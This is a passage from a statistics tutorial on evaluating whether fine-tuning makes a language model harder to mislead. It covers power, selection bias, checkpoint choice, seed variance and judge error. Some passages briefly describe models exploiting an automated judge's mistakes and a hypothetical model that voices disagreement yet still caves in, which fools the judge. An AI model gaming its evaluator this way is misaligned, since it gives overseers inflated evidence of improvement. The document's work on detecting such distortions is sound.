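Kotawala found a similar problem on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Two models with neighbouring ranks differed by 6.6 points. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 after allowing for how they are grouped by subject. Much of the gap came from particular subjects, so adding questions in the same subjects would provide little new information. Fine-tuning could easily produce a similarly uneven gap if its training examples cover only some of the situations in the test.

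### How many prompts a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a true drop of a stated size. Researchers often aim for 80%, which means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing such a drop.

Call the true drop D and the share of discordant pairs d, and score each prompt +1, −1 or 0 as before. The average score is D and the average squared score is d, so the variance is d − D². If there were no true drop, the variance would be d. A measured drop is therefore significant if it exceeds 1.96√(d/n). For 80% of measured drops to exceed this threshold, D has to be 0.84 standard errors above it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre:

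D = 1.96√(d/n) + 0.84√((d − D²)/n)

Solving for the number of prompts gives

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − D²))² / D²

If the true drop is 18 points and 34% of pairs are discordant, as in the developer's data, the formula gives about 80 prompts. With 50 prompts, the power is only about 59% for the asymptotic test, which the formula describes, and about 52% for the stricter exact test.

| True drop | Prompts needed, 20% discordant | Prompts needed, 30% discordant | Prompts needed, 40% discordant | Power with 50 prompts, 30% discordant |
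|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 625 | 940 | 1,250 | 9% |
| 10 points | 155 | 235 | 310 | 25% |
| 20 points | 37 | 56 | 76 | 75% |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts. A set of 50 is enough to detect very large improvements, but a developer who would be pleased with a 5-point drop is unlikely to detect it.

The share of discordant pairs is harder to guess than the failure rates, so a small pilot test helps. Without one, the developer can estimate the share by assuming that the two models' failures are unrelated. For failure rates of 36% and 18%, this gives 41%, which requires about 97 prompts. If fine-tuning only fixed failures and introduced none, the share would be 18%, and 41 prompts would be enough.

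A developer who knows the correlation between the verdicts can also estimate how many shared questions are needed by multiplying the number per model for an unpaired test by one minus the correlation. In Kotawala's example, with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, a paired test requires 1,028 shared questions. An unpaired test would need about 1,471 questions per model, and multiplying this by 0.70 gives 1,030. The shortcut fails if the developer starts from the formula for comparing a single rate with a fixed value. That formula leaves out the second model's noise, so it gives 736 questions, which the multiplication reduces to 515, about half the correct number.

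Miller's version of the formula separates the variation between prompts from the variation between responses, so it also shows how much repeated responses help. He suggests at least 1,000 questions for new evaluations, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. That number is too high because of an arithmetic error. Two scores that each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5 differ with a variance of 1/12, but Miller uses 1/9. The corrected number is about 727. Under the same assumptions, with random responses added, a test with 50 prompts and one response to each has 80% power only for differences of at least 26 points. Collecting ten responses per prompt would lower this to 14 points and may take less work than writing more prompts.

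Before the test, developers should choose the drop to use in the formula, based on how large a drop would matter to users. Power calculated afterwards from the measured drop adds no information beyond the p-value. A p-value of exactly 0.05, for example, always gives a power of about 50%. The 59% above is the power of a 50-prompt test if the true drop is 18 points, not evidence that it is.

### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate the drop

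With 17 discordant pairs, a split is significant on the exact test only if it is at least as lopsided as 13 to 4. A 13-to-4 split corresponds to a drop of 18 points, which is what the developer measured. If the true drop were 10 points, any significant result in the right direction from 17 discordant pairs would overstate it by at least 8 points.

More generally, significant results from small tests tend to overstate the true drop, because only unusually large measured drops reach significance. Suppose the true drop is 10 points and 34% of pairs are discordant. With 50 prompts, about 22% of tests would find a significant drop, and the normal approximation puts the average of those drops at about 21 points. With 265 prompts, 80% would find one, and the average falls to about 11 points because most measured drops are now large enough to be significant.

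The developer cannot correct for this precisely without knowing the true drop. But if they report the 18-point drop only because it was significant, they should expect a smaller drop on new prompts, and the repeat will need enough prompts to detect it. Reporting the result regardless of its p-value avoids selecting for significance.

### What a non-significant result means

If the developer had obtained 12 against 4, with a p-value of 0.077, the result would not show that the fine-tuning had no effect. If the true drop were 18 points, about four in ten tests of this size would miss it, even with the asymptotic version of the test. The Bonett–Price interval for this result runs from about zero to 31 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no improvement to a very large one.

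Large test sets can leave the same uncertainty when the difference is small. Kotawala describes two models that differ by 0.46 points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning. The asymptotic test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054. It would make little sense to call the models different based on one p-value and equal based on the other.

To show that fine-tuning changed little, the developer has to decide what range of changes would be unimportant and then obtain an interval that lies entirely within that range. If the limit is 5 points in either direction and 34% of pairs are discordant, this takes about 520 prompts even when the measured drop is zero.

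## Selected prompts, selected checkpoints and single training runs

The formulas for sampling error assume that the developer chose the 50 prompts and the fine-tuned model without looking at how they scored. But developers often collect prompts that they know the baseline fails, because a test that the baseline mostly passes leaves little room for improvement. They also save several versions of the fine-tuned model and keep the one that scores best. Either habit can produce a large measured drop in failures even when fine-tuning has not improved the model.

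### Prompts chosen because the baseline failed on them

Suppose the developer writes 100 candidate prompts, runs the baseline once on each, and keeps the 50 on which it fails. The baseline's thrown-off rate is then 100% by construction. But some of those failures were due to chance, so on a second run the baseline will handle some of these prompts correctly, and the rate will fall even though the model hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

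How far it falls depends on how much the prompts differ. Suppose their failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A prompt with failure probability p enters the test set with probability p and then fails again with probability p. The share of candidates that fail twice is therefore the average of p², which is 1/3, while the share that fail the first time is the average of p, which is 1/2. Among the selected prompts, the failure rate on the second run is

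(1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

The thrown-off rate would drop from 100% to about 67% without any training. About 17 of the 50 prompts would look fixed, and none could look broken, because the test set includes no prompts that the baseline passed. The exact McNemar test gives a 17-to-0 split a p-value of about 0.00002, so a statistically significant result here would not show that training had helped.

More generally, if the candidate prompts have an average failure probability m and a variance v between prompts, those that failed the first run fail the second at a rate of m + v/m. With an average of 36% and half of the total variance between prompts, that rate is 68%. Selecting only prompts that fail repeatedly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, prompts that have failed three times in a row still pass a fourth run one time in five.

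*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by testing Qwen3-8B twice on the same competition maths problems, with no training in between. The model made 128 attempts at each problem in each round. It never solved 25 of the problems in the first round, but it solved 7 of those 25 at least once in the second. A statistic that researchers use to show that models have acquired new abilities would have counted all seven. Across 110 such comparisons of the unchanged model with itself, the false rate of new abilities was 17.6%.

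The image-question benchmark by Dang and colleagues has the same structure. They kept questions on which a cue had misled at least six of twelve models, then measured the misleading rate of the same twelve models on those questions. On the hardest group, the questions that had misled all twelve, the misleading rate averaged about 91% for cues that named a false answer. Regression to the mean may explain why this was not 100%, though any change in the cues between the two rounds would also matter. Either way, the gap of about 9 percentage points is far too small to account for the rate of about 7% after fine-tuning.

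### Measuring the baseline again on fresh responses

To fix this, the developer can run the baseline again on the 50 chosen prompts, discard the responses used to select them, and compare the fine-tuned model with the second run. In the example above, the baseline would then start from 67%, and fine-tuning with no effect would on average leave it there. This requires only 50 extra responses.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used this method on 150 small safety-trained models, with 20 responses from each model to every prompt. They used half of the responses to find the tenth of prompts on which each model was weakest, and the other half to score the model.

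Fresh responses remove the luck from the baseline's score, but the test set still consists of prompts that the baseline tends to fail. Suppose fine-tuning only changes which prompts the model tends to fail, so that the fine-tuned model's failure probabilities are also spread evenly between 0 and 1 but are unrelated to the baseline's. Both models then fail on half of all candidate prompts. On the selected prompts, however, the baseline fails 67% of the time and the fine-tuned model 50%, a drop of 17 points when the true drop is zero.

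Real models are less extreme. When Chang and colleagues took the prompts on which one model was weakest and tried them on another with the same training data but a separate pretraining run, the second model failed about 7% (relative) less often than the first. When the two models differed only in the random seed of their safety training, the difference was under 1%. But both models in each pair had received the same kind of safety training. The developer's fine-tuning is meant to change how the model responds, so it could do more to change which prompts the model fails on.

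Filtering a test set against one model was already controversial before chatbots became common. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that the resulting set can be unfairly hard for other models built on the same pretrained model. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warned that filtering can remove whole skills from a test because the filtering model has already mastered them. In a before-and-after comparison, removing the prompts that the baseline passes hides damage from fine-tuning, because new failures can only appear on those prompts.

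The developer can avoid the problem by testing both models on all 100 candidates. If that is too expensive, they can add a random sample of the prompts the baseline passed and weight each group by its share of the candidates. A drop measured only on the selected prompts is still worth reporting, but as a result for prompts the baseline failed.

### The best of several checkpoints

Fine-tuning software usually saves several versions of the model during training, called checkpoints. Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints, all with a true thrown-off rate of 30%, and tests each on 50 prompts. The standard error of each score is 6.5 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors below the true rate, or about 20%. If the developer reports that score, they will overstate the drop by about 10 points.

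Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, analyse this kind of selection when the candidates share part of their error. For checkpoints with equal true rates, the average bias comes to

bias = κ × SE × √(1 − r)

Here κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are checkpoints, and r is the correlation between the checkpoints' errors. If all the checkpoints answer the same prompts, an easy set of prompts lowers all their scores and has little influence on which one wins. The bias is therefore smaller than with separate prompts:

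| Checkpoints | κ | Bias, independent errors | Bias, correlation 0.5 | Bias, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.7 points | 2.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7.5 points | 5.3 points | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10.0 points | 7.1 points | 4.5 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 12.1 points | 8.6 points | 5.4 points |

Some of the winner's lead is real if the checkpoints truly differ. In Hu and Tang's model, the real share is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true rates and e is the part of the standard error that the checkpoints don't share. Suppose the true rates of the ten checkpoints have a standard deviation of 3 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, which makes e about 4.6 points. The best checkpoint will beat the average by about 8.4 points on the test, but only 2.5 of those points are real. Picking the best checkpoint is still sensible because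 the developer gets a slightly better model, but it is a mistake to report the score used to pick it.

Hu and Tang also measured the bias in practice. In each round, they had Qwen language models write four new versions of their own instructions, and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction. They also scored the instructions on 600 items not used for selection. After 11 to 20 rounds, the selection items overstated the improvement over the starting instruction by an average of 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. These experiments selected instructions rather than checkpoints and reused the same items in every round, so the numbers won't carry over exactly. Still, the developer's test has close to 64 items, and a bias of 7 points would be a large part of an 18-point drop.

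### Choosing among judge prompts, metrics and wordings

A developer can also select this way after training. If one instruction to the judge model shows no improvement, another might. The developer could also switch from the thrown-off rate to a severity score, or report only the results for hostile users. If fine-tuning changed nothing, and each of five independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With ten tests it is 40%.

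The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with five tests each p-value must be below 0.01. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. The developer's p-value of 0.049 is above the Bonferroni threshold for even two tests, which is 0.025. For confidence intervals, correcting for ten comparisons raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.81, which widens the developer's simple interval from 3–33 points to between −4 and 40.

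These corrections are stricter than necessary when the tests are strongly correlated, as they would be if five judge prompts labelled the same responses. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each test item a random weight and uses the same weight in every comparison, which preserves the correlations. But no method can correct for comparisons that the developer tried and left out. A wider interval also doesn't remove the bias in the measured drop, because it is still centred on the best result.

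In a 2026 experiment on prompt wording, researchers tried 26 rewordings on 14 models in tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which gave them about 1,000 combinations to compare. Most of the effects were inconsistent. One clear pattern was that models became more sycophantic when the prompt presented the situation as hypothetical, but the researchers acknowledged that they had picked this result out of many. In the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed almost every model's score by more than repeating the original did. Wording therefore seems to matter, but each test had only two or three underlying prompts, so the experiment can't show which wordings matter in general.

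The developer should settle the wording, the metric and the judge prompt before seeing the drop. Agreement with human labels is a good reason to choose a judge prompt. Choosing the prompt that shows the largest drop favours judge errors that happen to make the fine-tuned model look better.

### A final test set

The simplest protection is to make every choice on one set of prompts, then test the baseline and the chosen checkpoint once on another. In Hu and Tang's experiments, testing on 64 unused items was enough to remove the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

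*PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meanings, saved a checkpoint after every training step and used a fixed rule to pick the one with the highest accuracy on a separate selection set. That set shared no items with the training data or the final benchmarks, so chance results on the benchmarks could not determine which checkpoint was picked. But the selection score came from the same judge that had supplied the training reward, so the rule could still favour a checkpoint that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

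If the developer chooses the checkpoint on 25 of the 50 prompts and tests it on the other 25, the standard error of the drop rises from 7.8 points to about 11. Zhang and colleagues make fuller use of a small set by splitting it many times. In each split, they use one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and then they average the scores over all splits. This average estimates how well the selection rule performs, which may differ from how well the released checkpoint performs. Their theory also requires a rule that shifts weight smoothly between candidates, so it doesn't directly cover the common rule of taking the top scorer.

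It may be easier to choose the last checkpoint by default and test it on all 50 prompts. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies the same bias in model leaderboards and reports that correcting the scores makes them less inflated but still leaves nearly tied models hard to rank. Ten checkpoints from one training run may well be nearly tied. If so, the developer loses little by not choosing between them.

A final test set works only as long as its results don't influence the model. If the developer sees a disappointing drop, changes the training data and tests again on the same prompts, the final set has become another selection set.

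### Test prompts from the same source as the training data

Even without selection, a test set can resemble the training data too closely. Suppose the developer writes 500 prompts from ten templates, trains on 450 of them and tests on the other 50. No prompt appears in both sets, so the result is a fair estimate of how the model handles more prompts from those ten templates. But it can't be used to tell whether the model has learned to resist misleading users or only to recognise the templates, because both would produce the same score. The confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty, since it measures only the variation among prompts from those templates.

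Dang and colleagues took their training and test questions from existing benchmarks and removed any overlap between the two sets. They then checked the fine-tuned models on SEED-Bench, which they had not used to build their test set. The misleading rate there was 7.02%, almost the same as the 6.97% on their own test, so the improvement carried over to new questions. But when they trained models only on cues that named a false answer, the misleading rate for subtler cues did not fall significantly. A test containing only cues that named a false answer would not have shown this.

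Even test prompts from a public benchmark may overlap with the training data. Chang and colleagues trained their models on safety data that included attack prompts collected from the internet, and some of those prompts also appeared in the benchmarks they wanted to use. They removed test prompts that shared long enough runs of text with the training data. This kind of filter finds copies but can miss paraphrases and new prompts from the same template.

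The developer could keep whole templates out of the training data, but holding out three of ten leaves only three clusters to test on. A better option is for someone else, preferably someone who hasn't seen the training set, to write the test prompts and include disturbances the training examples don't cover.

### One checkpoint or a training method

A comparison that avoids all these problems is enough to decide whether to release the tested checkpoint. But it isn't enough to show that the training method makes models harder to mislead, because that claim covers every model the method could produce.

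Two training runs with the same data and settings produce different models. The random seed typically sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any weights that fine-tuning adds. To estimate the method's effect, the developer has to repeat the training with several seeds and treat the drop measured in each run as one observation. The standard error of the average drop is the standard deviation of those drops divided by the square root of the number of runs.

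Suppose three runs produce drops of 18, 8 and 13 points. The average is 13, the standard deviation is 5 and the standard error is 2.9. With so few runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from about 1 to 25 points. With the same standard deviation, five runs would reduce the margin from 12 points to 6, while two runs would increase it to 45 because the multiplier would be 12.7. Two runs can therefore show that results vary, but they give a very imprecise estimate of how much.

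Combining the three runs into 150 pairs of verdicts and applying McNemar's test would be wrong, because verdicts from the same run are not independent evidence about the method. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of training a model on its own answers. Pooling two training seeds gave a p-value of 0.0076, but they declined to treat it as a finding because the calculation ignores how much results might differ with other seeds.

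The interval from 1 to 25 points also treats the 50 prompts as fixed. More runs on the same prompts can't correct for prompts that happen to favor the method. If the choice of prompts contributes a standard error of 7 points and the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, the total standard error for R runs is √(7² + 5²/R). That is 8.6 points with one run, 7.6 with three and 7.2 with ten. A developer with few prompts therefore needs more prompts as well as more runs.

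Sampling more responses from one trained model doesn't replace retraining. For *SHARD* (2026), a method for making models safe without making them less helpful, the researchers lacked the resources to retrain every model with several seeds, so they sampled five responses to each prompt from each of two of their seven fine-tuned models. They reported that the results were stable, but noted that this does not substitute for repeated training.

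### How much scores vary between training runs

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how seeds and other details affect safety scores. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on the general question-and-answer datasets Dolly and Alpaca, with safety-related questions removed. They repeated every training run with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Together with a set of control runs, this produced 150 checkpoints. Each checkpoint responded to 440 harmful requests, and one judge model labelled whether each response fulfilled the request.

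The largest gap the researchers found between seeds was for Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four passes, which fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Most seeds will differ by less. Random sampling at a temperature of 0.7 explains part of the 9-point gap, but with 440 requests, it would typically spread five scores from one model over less than 5 points. Fine-tuning made both open models fulfil substantially more harmful requests in every case, so the direction of the effect was more stable than its size.

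Smaller effects depended more on the choice of seed. The fine-tuned Llama models were on average more harmful at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model might have found the opposite. The Mistral models showed no clear effect of temperature. Fine-tuning did much less damage when Fraser and colleagues kept the training questions but had Llama write the answers, and one pass over its own answers to the Dolly questions made the model safer. GPT-4o-mini became safer on average after fine-tuning, possibly because of safeguards in OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but its scores also varied widely between seeds.

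Newer studies show that how much the seed matters depends heavily on the method. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own majority answers to maths problems, and accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with three different seeds. Training on answers the model had got right raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points with every seed. A third method, based on reinforcement learning, made the model repeat itself endlessly on hard problems with all three seeds, but this happened after one round of training in one run and after three in another. The researchers recommend at least three seeds for any such comparison.

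*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) held everything except the seed fixed and found that variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error researchers usually report. By contrast, *DACE* (2026), a safety-training method in which an attacking and a defending model improve together, beat a rival method by far more than variation between seeds could explain. With three seeds each, the two methods' average attack success rates on one benchmark differed by 12.8 points, while the standard deviations between seeds were 0.7 and 1.6 points. The same runs showed that the methods' small differences in following ordinary instructions were noise.

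In all these studies the seed affected only the fine-tuning, but the model that the developer starts from also depends on chance. Chang and colleagues separated the two effects by using three pretraining runs for each of 25 datasets and giving every resulting model the same safety training with two seeds. Differences between pretraining runs on the same data accounted for 32% of the variance in how often models failed, the safety-training seed for 19%, and the choice of dataset for the rest. These models had only a billion parameters, so the shares may differ for larger ones. A developer who always fine-tunes the same baseline can ignore the variation between pretraining runs, but the result applies only to that baseline. To claim that the method works on other models, the developer has to try it on several of them.

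## How judge mistakes change the measured drop

The calculations so far assume that the judge model's verdicts are correct, because they count as failures the responses that it labelled "thrown off" (18 for the baseline and 9 for the fine-tuned model). If the judge makes mistakes, the measured drop may be too small, too large or entirely spurious, depending on the kind of mistake and on whether the judge makes it equally often for both models.

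### Missed failures and false alarms

A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly thrown-off responses that it labels thrown off. With a sensitivity of 0.90, it misses one failure in ten. Its specificity is the share of responses that are truly not thrown off that it labels so. With a specificity of 0.90, it raises a false alarm on one good response in ten. Youden's J combines the two:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

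A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge whose verdicts carry no information has a J of 0. For example, a judge that labels every response "not thrown off" has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its J is 0. If 10% of the responses are thrown off, this judge is still right 90% of the time.

Papers differ in which label they treat as positive. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, define sensitivity as the share of correct responses that the judge accepts. When failure is the positive label, that same share is the specificity. Switching the positive label swaps sensitivity and specificity, so J stays the same (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025, *Balanced Accuracy*).

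### From the true rate to the measured rate

The judge's "thrown off" verdicts include the real failures it catches and its false alarms, so on average

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. The baseline's measured failure rate of 36% then corresponds to a true rate of 32.5%, because 0.325 × 0.90 + 0.675 × 0.10 = 0.36. The baseline would truly fail on about 16 of the 50 prompts. On average, the judge would catch 14.6 of these failures and add 3.4 false alarms, for a total of 18 measured failures.

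The fine-tuned model's measured failure rate of 18% corresponds to a true rate of 10%. The judge would catch 4.5 of the model's 5 true failures and add 4.5 false alarms, so half of the nine reported failures would be false alarms.

False alarms make up a larger share of the failures a judge reports as a model improves, because there are fewer real failures to catch and more good responses to misjudge. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) estimates that 63% of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 5% of cases contained a fault, but only 25% would be if 1% of cases did. Even if the developer's fine-tuned model never failed, a judge with a specificity of 0.90 would on average report a thrown-off rate of 10%.

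### When the judge errs equally on both models

The formula for the measured rate can be rewritten as

measured rate = J × true rate + (1 − specificity)

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models' responses, the last term cancels when we subtract one rate from the other:

measured drop = J × true drop

With both values at 0.90, J is 0.80. The true drop is 32.5 − 10 = 22.5 points, and the measured drop is 0.80 × 22.5 = 18 points. The judge understates the improvement by 4.5 points because it overstates the baseline's rate by 3.5 points and the fine-tuned model's by 8. Crayton (2026) makes the general point in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* that equal error rates can still distort two rates by different amounts if the true rates differ.

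If the judge's error rates are the same before and after fine-tuning, the measured drop is on average J times the true drop, so judge mistakes don't create a drop on average when nothing has changed. A paired test for any change therefore remains valid, but it is less likely to detect a real improvement. If the share of discordant pairs stays the same, the number of prompts needed grows roughly with 1/J², so a judge with a J of 0.80 requires about 56% more prompts than a perfect judge.

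The judge's errors also affect the counts of discordant pairs. The developer's table shows 13 fixed prompts and 4 new failures. If the judge errs independently on the two responses to each prompt, about 12 real fixes and fewer than one real new failure would produce these counts on average. Roughly three of the four apparent new failures would be false alarms on prompts where neither model failed. The developer should read those four responses before concluding that fine-tuning caused any new failures.

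When a judge's error rates are the same on both models, the best judge for comparing them is the one with the highest J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which isn't always the most accurate one. Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 labelled responses, of which 8.3% violate a policy. One judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and the other has 0.57 and 0.92. The second judge is right more often, 90% of the time compared with 85%, because most responses are harmless and it wrongly flags fewer of them. But its J is 0.49, compared with 0.61 for the first. A true difference of 20 points between two models would appear as about 10 points with the second judge and 12 with the first.

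Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices between three judges. In 75% of the choices, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that best ordered the tested models, compared with 68% for the judge with the highest ordinary accuracy. Balanced accuracy ranks judges exactly as J does. The simulated judges had sensitivities and specificities drawn at random between 0 and 1, so many were much worse than any judge a developer would use, and the advantage may differ in practice. The researchers acknowledge that their argument assumes the judge's error rates are the same for every model it compares.

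### When the judge's errors change after fine-tuning

Now suppose the fine-tuning did nothing useful, and the true rate stays at 32.5%. The fine-tuned model still gives in to misleading users, but it has learned to open with a firm disagreement before doing so, and the judge often stops at the disagreement. Suppose this lowers the judge's sensitivity by 0.24, from 0.90 to 0.66. The measured rate for the fine-tuned model is then

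0.325 × 0.66 + 0.675 × 0.10 = 28.2%

The developer would see a drop of 7.8 points although the model gives in as often as before. This is differential judge error, and when the true rate is unchanged, the drop it creates is

spurious drop = true rate × fall in sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × rise in specificity

Because of the second term, the measured rate can drop simply because the judge is more accurate on the fine-tuned model's replies. Suppose the baseline apologises to angry users even when it doesn't cave in, and the judge mistakes some of those apologies for caving in. If the fine-tuned model stops apologising and the judge's specificity rises from 0.90 to 1.00, the measured rate falls by another 6.75 points.

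Differential error can also reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points lower, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's (specificity of 0.75 and 0.99, with "wrong" as the positive label). A second judge also reversed the order. The two models are unrelated, so they may differ more than a model does before and after fine-tuning. The judges saw only the models' reasoning, with the final answers removed, so some of the rejected answers may have been correct but poorly argued.

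The spurious 7.8 points assume that the true rate never changed, so subtracting them from the measured drop of 18 points would give a wrong estimate of the true drop (10.2 points). If sensitivity fell to 0.66 and the measured rate after fine-tuning was 18%, the formula gives a true rate of 14.3%. The true drop would then be 18.2 points, almost exactly the measured drop. The judge would still shrink the real improvement, as with equal errors, but the extra missed failures would offset nearly all of the shrinkage.

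### How wrong the judge would have to be

The developer has no human labels, so it doesn't know the judge's true error rates. But it can still use the formula to calculate how much those error rates would have to change after fine-tuning to account for the whole drop. The calculation needs only the two measured rates and a guess at the judge's error rates on the baseline.

With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, the baseline's true rate is 32.5%. To produce an 18-point drop with no improvement, sensitivity would have to fall by 0.18/0.325 = 0.55, from 0.90 to about 0.35. The judge would go from catching nine failures in ten to missing about two in three. The answer depends on the guess, so it's worth trying several:

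| Sensitivity and specificity on the baseline | True baseline rate | Sensitivity that explains the whole drop | The same, if specificity also rises to 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 1.00 | 36.0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 32.5% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 and 0.95 | 41.3% | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 22.9% | 0.11 | 0.79 |

The last row is the most worrying. If the judge raised false alarms on a fifth of the baseline's good responses and none of the fine-tuned model's, that alone would account for 15 points of the 18-point drop. The judge's sensitivity would only have to fall from 0.90 to 0.79 to account for the other 3. A developer who considers only missed failures could be too confident.

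A small fall in the judge's sensitivity is enough to make the result compatible with no improvement, though only a very large one would account for the whole drop. The Bonett–Price interval for the developer's drop starts at 1.6 points. If sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.85, the measured drop would average 1.6 points even if fine-tuning did nothing.

Crayton uses a related check, counting how many labels would have to change to erase a difference. In a study of how models respond to follow-up prompts, changing 7 of 600 labels erased the smallest of three differences, while the largest required 50 changes. The developer's drop would disappear if nine of the 100 verdicts changed in the same direction.

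In an afternoon, the developer could read all 41 fine-tuned responses that the judge labelled "not thrown off" and look for failures it missed. If the whole drop came from a fall in sensitivity to 0.35, about 11 of the 41 would be missed failures. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.90, there would be fewer than one on average.

### Inconsistent verdicts and systematic errors

A judge may also give different verdicts when it reads the same response twice. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, repeated judgments agreed in 93.4% of cases. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 doesn't always solve the problem. In an experiment described in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), four judges ran ten times at temperature 0, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, mostly on close calls.

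Inconsistency and systematic error can produce the same sensitivity. One judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 might catch each failure nine times out of ten, while another always catches the same 90% of failures and always misses the rest. Repeated readings help only the first judge. A majority vote of five readings would catch 99% of failures with the first judge and still 90% with the second.

Taking a majority vote can make a judge worse. If the judge detects a certain kind of failure only 30% of the time, a majority of five readings will detect it only 16% of the time. Averaging the five verdicts avoids this because it removes some noise without changing the judge's sensitivity or specificity, but it also leaves any bias in the measured drop unchanged.

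Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models choose between the two responses in each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict for that pair. About 11 votes were enough to match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time. The response pairs were deliberately close in quality, so clearer cases would probably need fewer votes. Repeated votes only show which response the judge usually picks, and that choice may be wrong.

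Very consistent judges can be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on choices between two responses. Two judges scored above 0.95 for repeatability but favoured one position, choosing the response there about 63% and 69% of the time. A judge that reads one response at a time can't have this bias, but it could just as consistently count an apology as giving in.

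Asking the judge to explain its verdicts doesn't reliably expose its mistakes. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators and found that judges could give reasons that fitted their verdicts even when humans disagreed with those verdicts.

Some researchers flip labels at random to test whether judge errors would change their results. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) ran 1,000 such simulations and found that model rankings remained stable, but noted that this did not rule out systematic bias. Flipping labels at the same rate for every model mostly shrinks the differences between models, and it doesn't test what happens if the judge is more lenient towards one of them.

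### Why one agreement score is not enough

Developers often justify a judge by reporting its rate of agreement with humans, measured once on another model's responses. That rate shows that the judge can do the task, but the comparison depends on the judge's errors on the baseline's and the fine-tuned model's responses. In the example where sensitivity fell by 0.24 and nothing improved, the judge would grade 90% of the baseline's responses correctly and 82% of the fine-tuned model's. Its overall accuracy would be 86%, which many developers would find acceptable.

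Agreement also depends on how common failures are. If a model fails on only 10% of prompts, a fall in the judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.35 lowers agreement by just 5.5 points. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found a similar problem when they compared judges' verdicts on the same responses in six languages. On one set of responses, the judge Command-A's safety verdicts matched 98.7% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect, because nearly all the verdicts were the same.

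Crayton's study shows that an automatic scorer can be accurate overall and still give an unreliable comparison. The scorer had an F1 score of 0.916 (a common accuracy measure, with a maximum of 1), but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six types of prompt. With only 48 responses per type, a statistical test could not rule out equal underlying rates. The stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases. By the scorer's labels, one type of prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points. By a second rater's labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The second rater was also a language model, so the study shows that the result depends on the rater, but it doesn't show whose labels were right.

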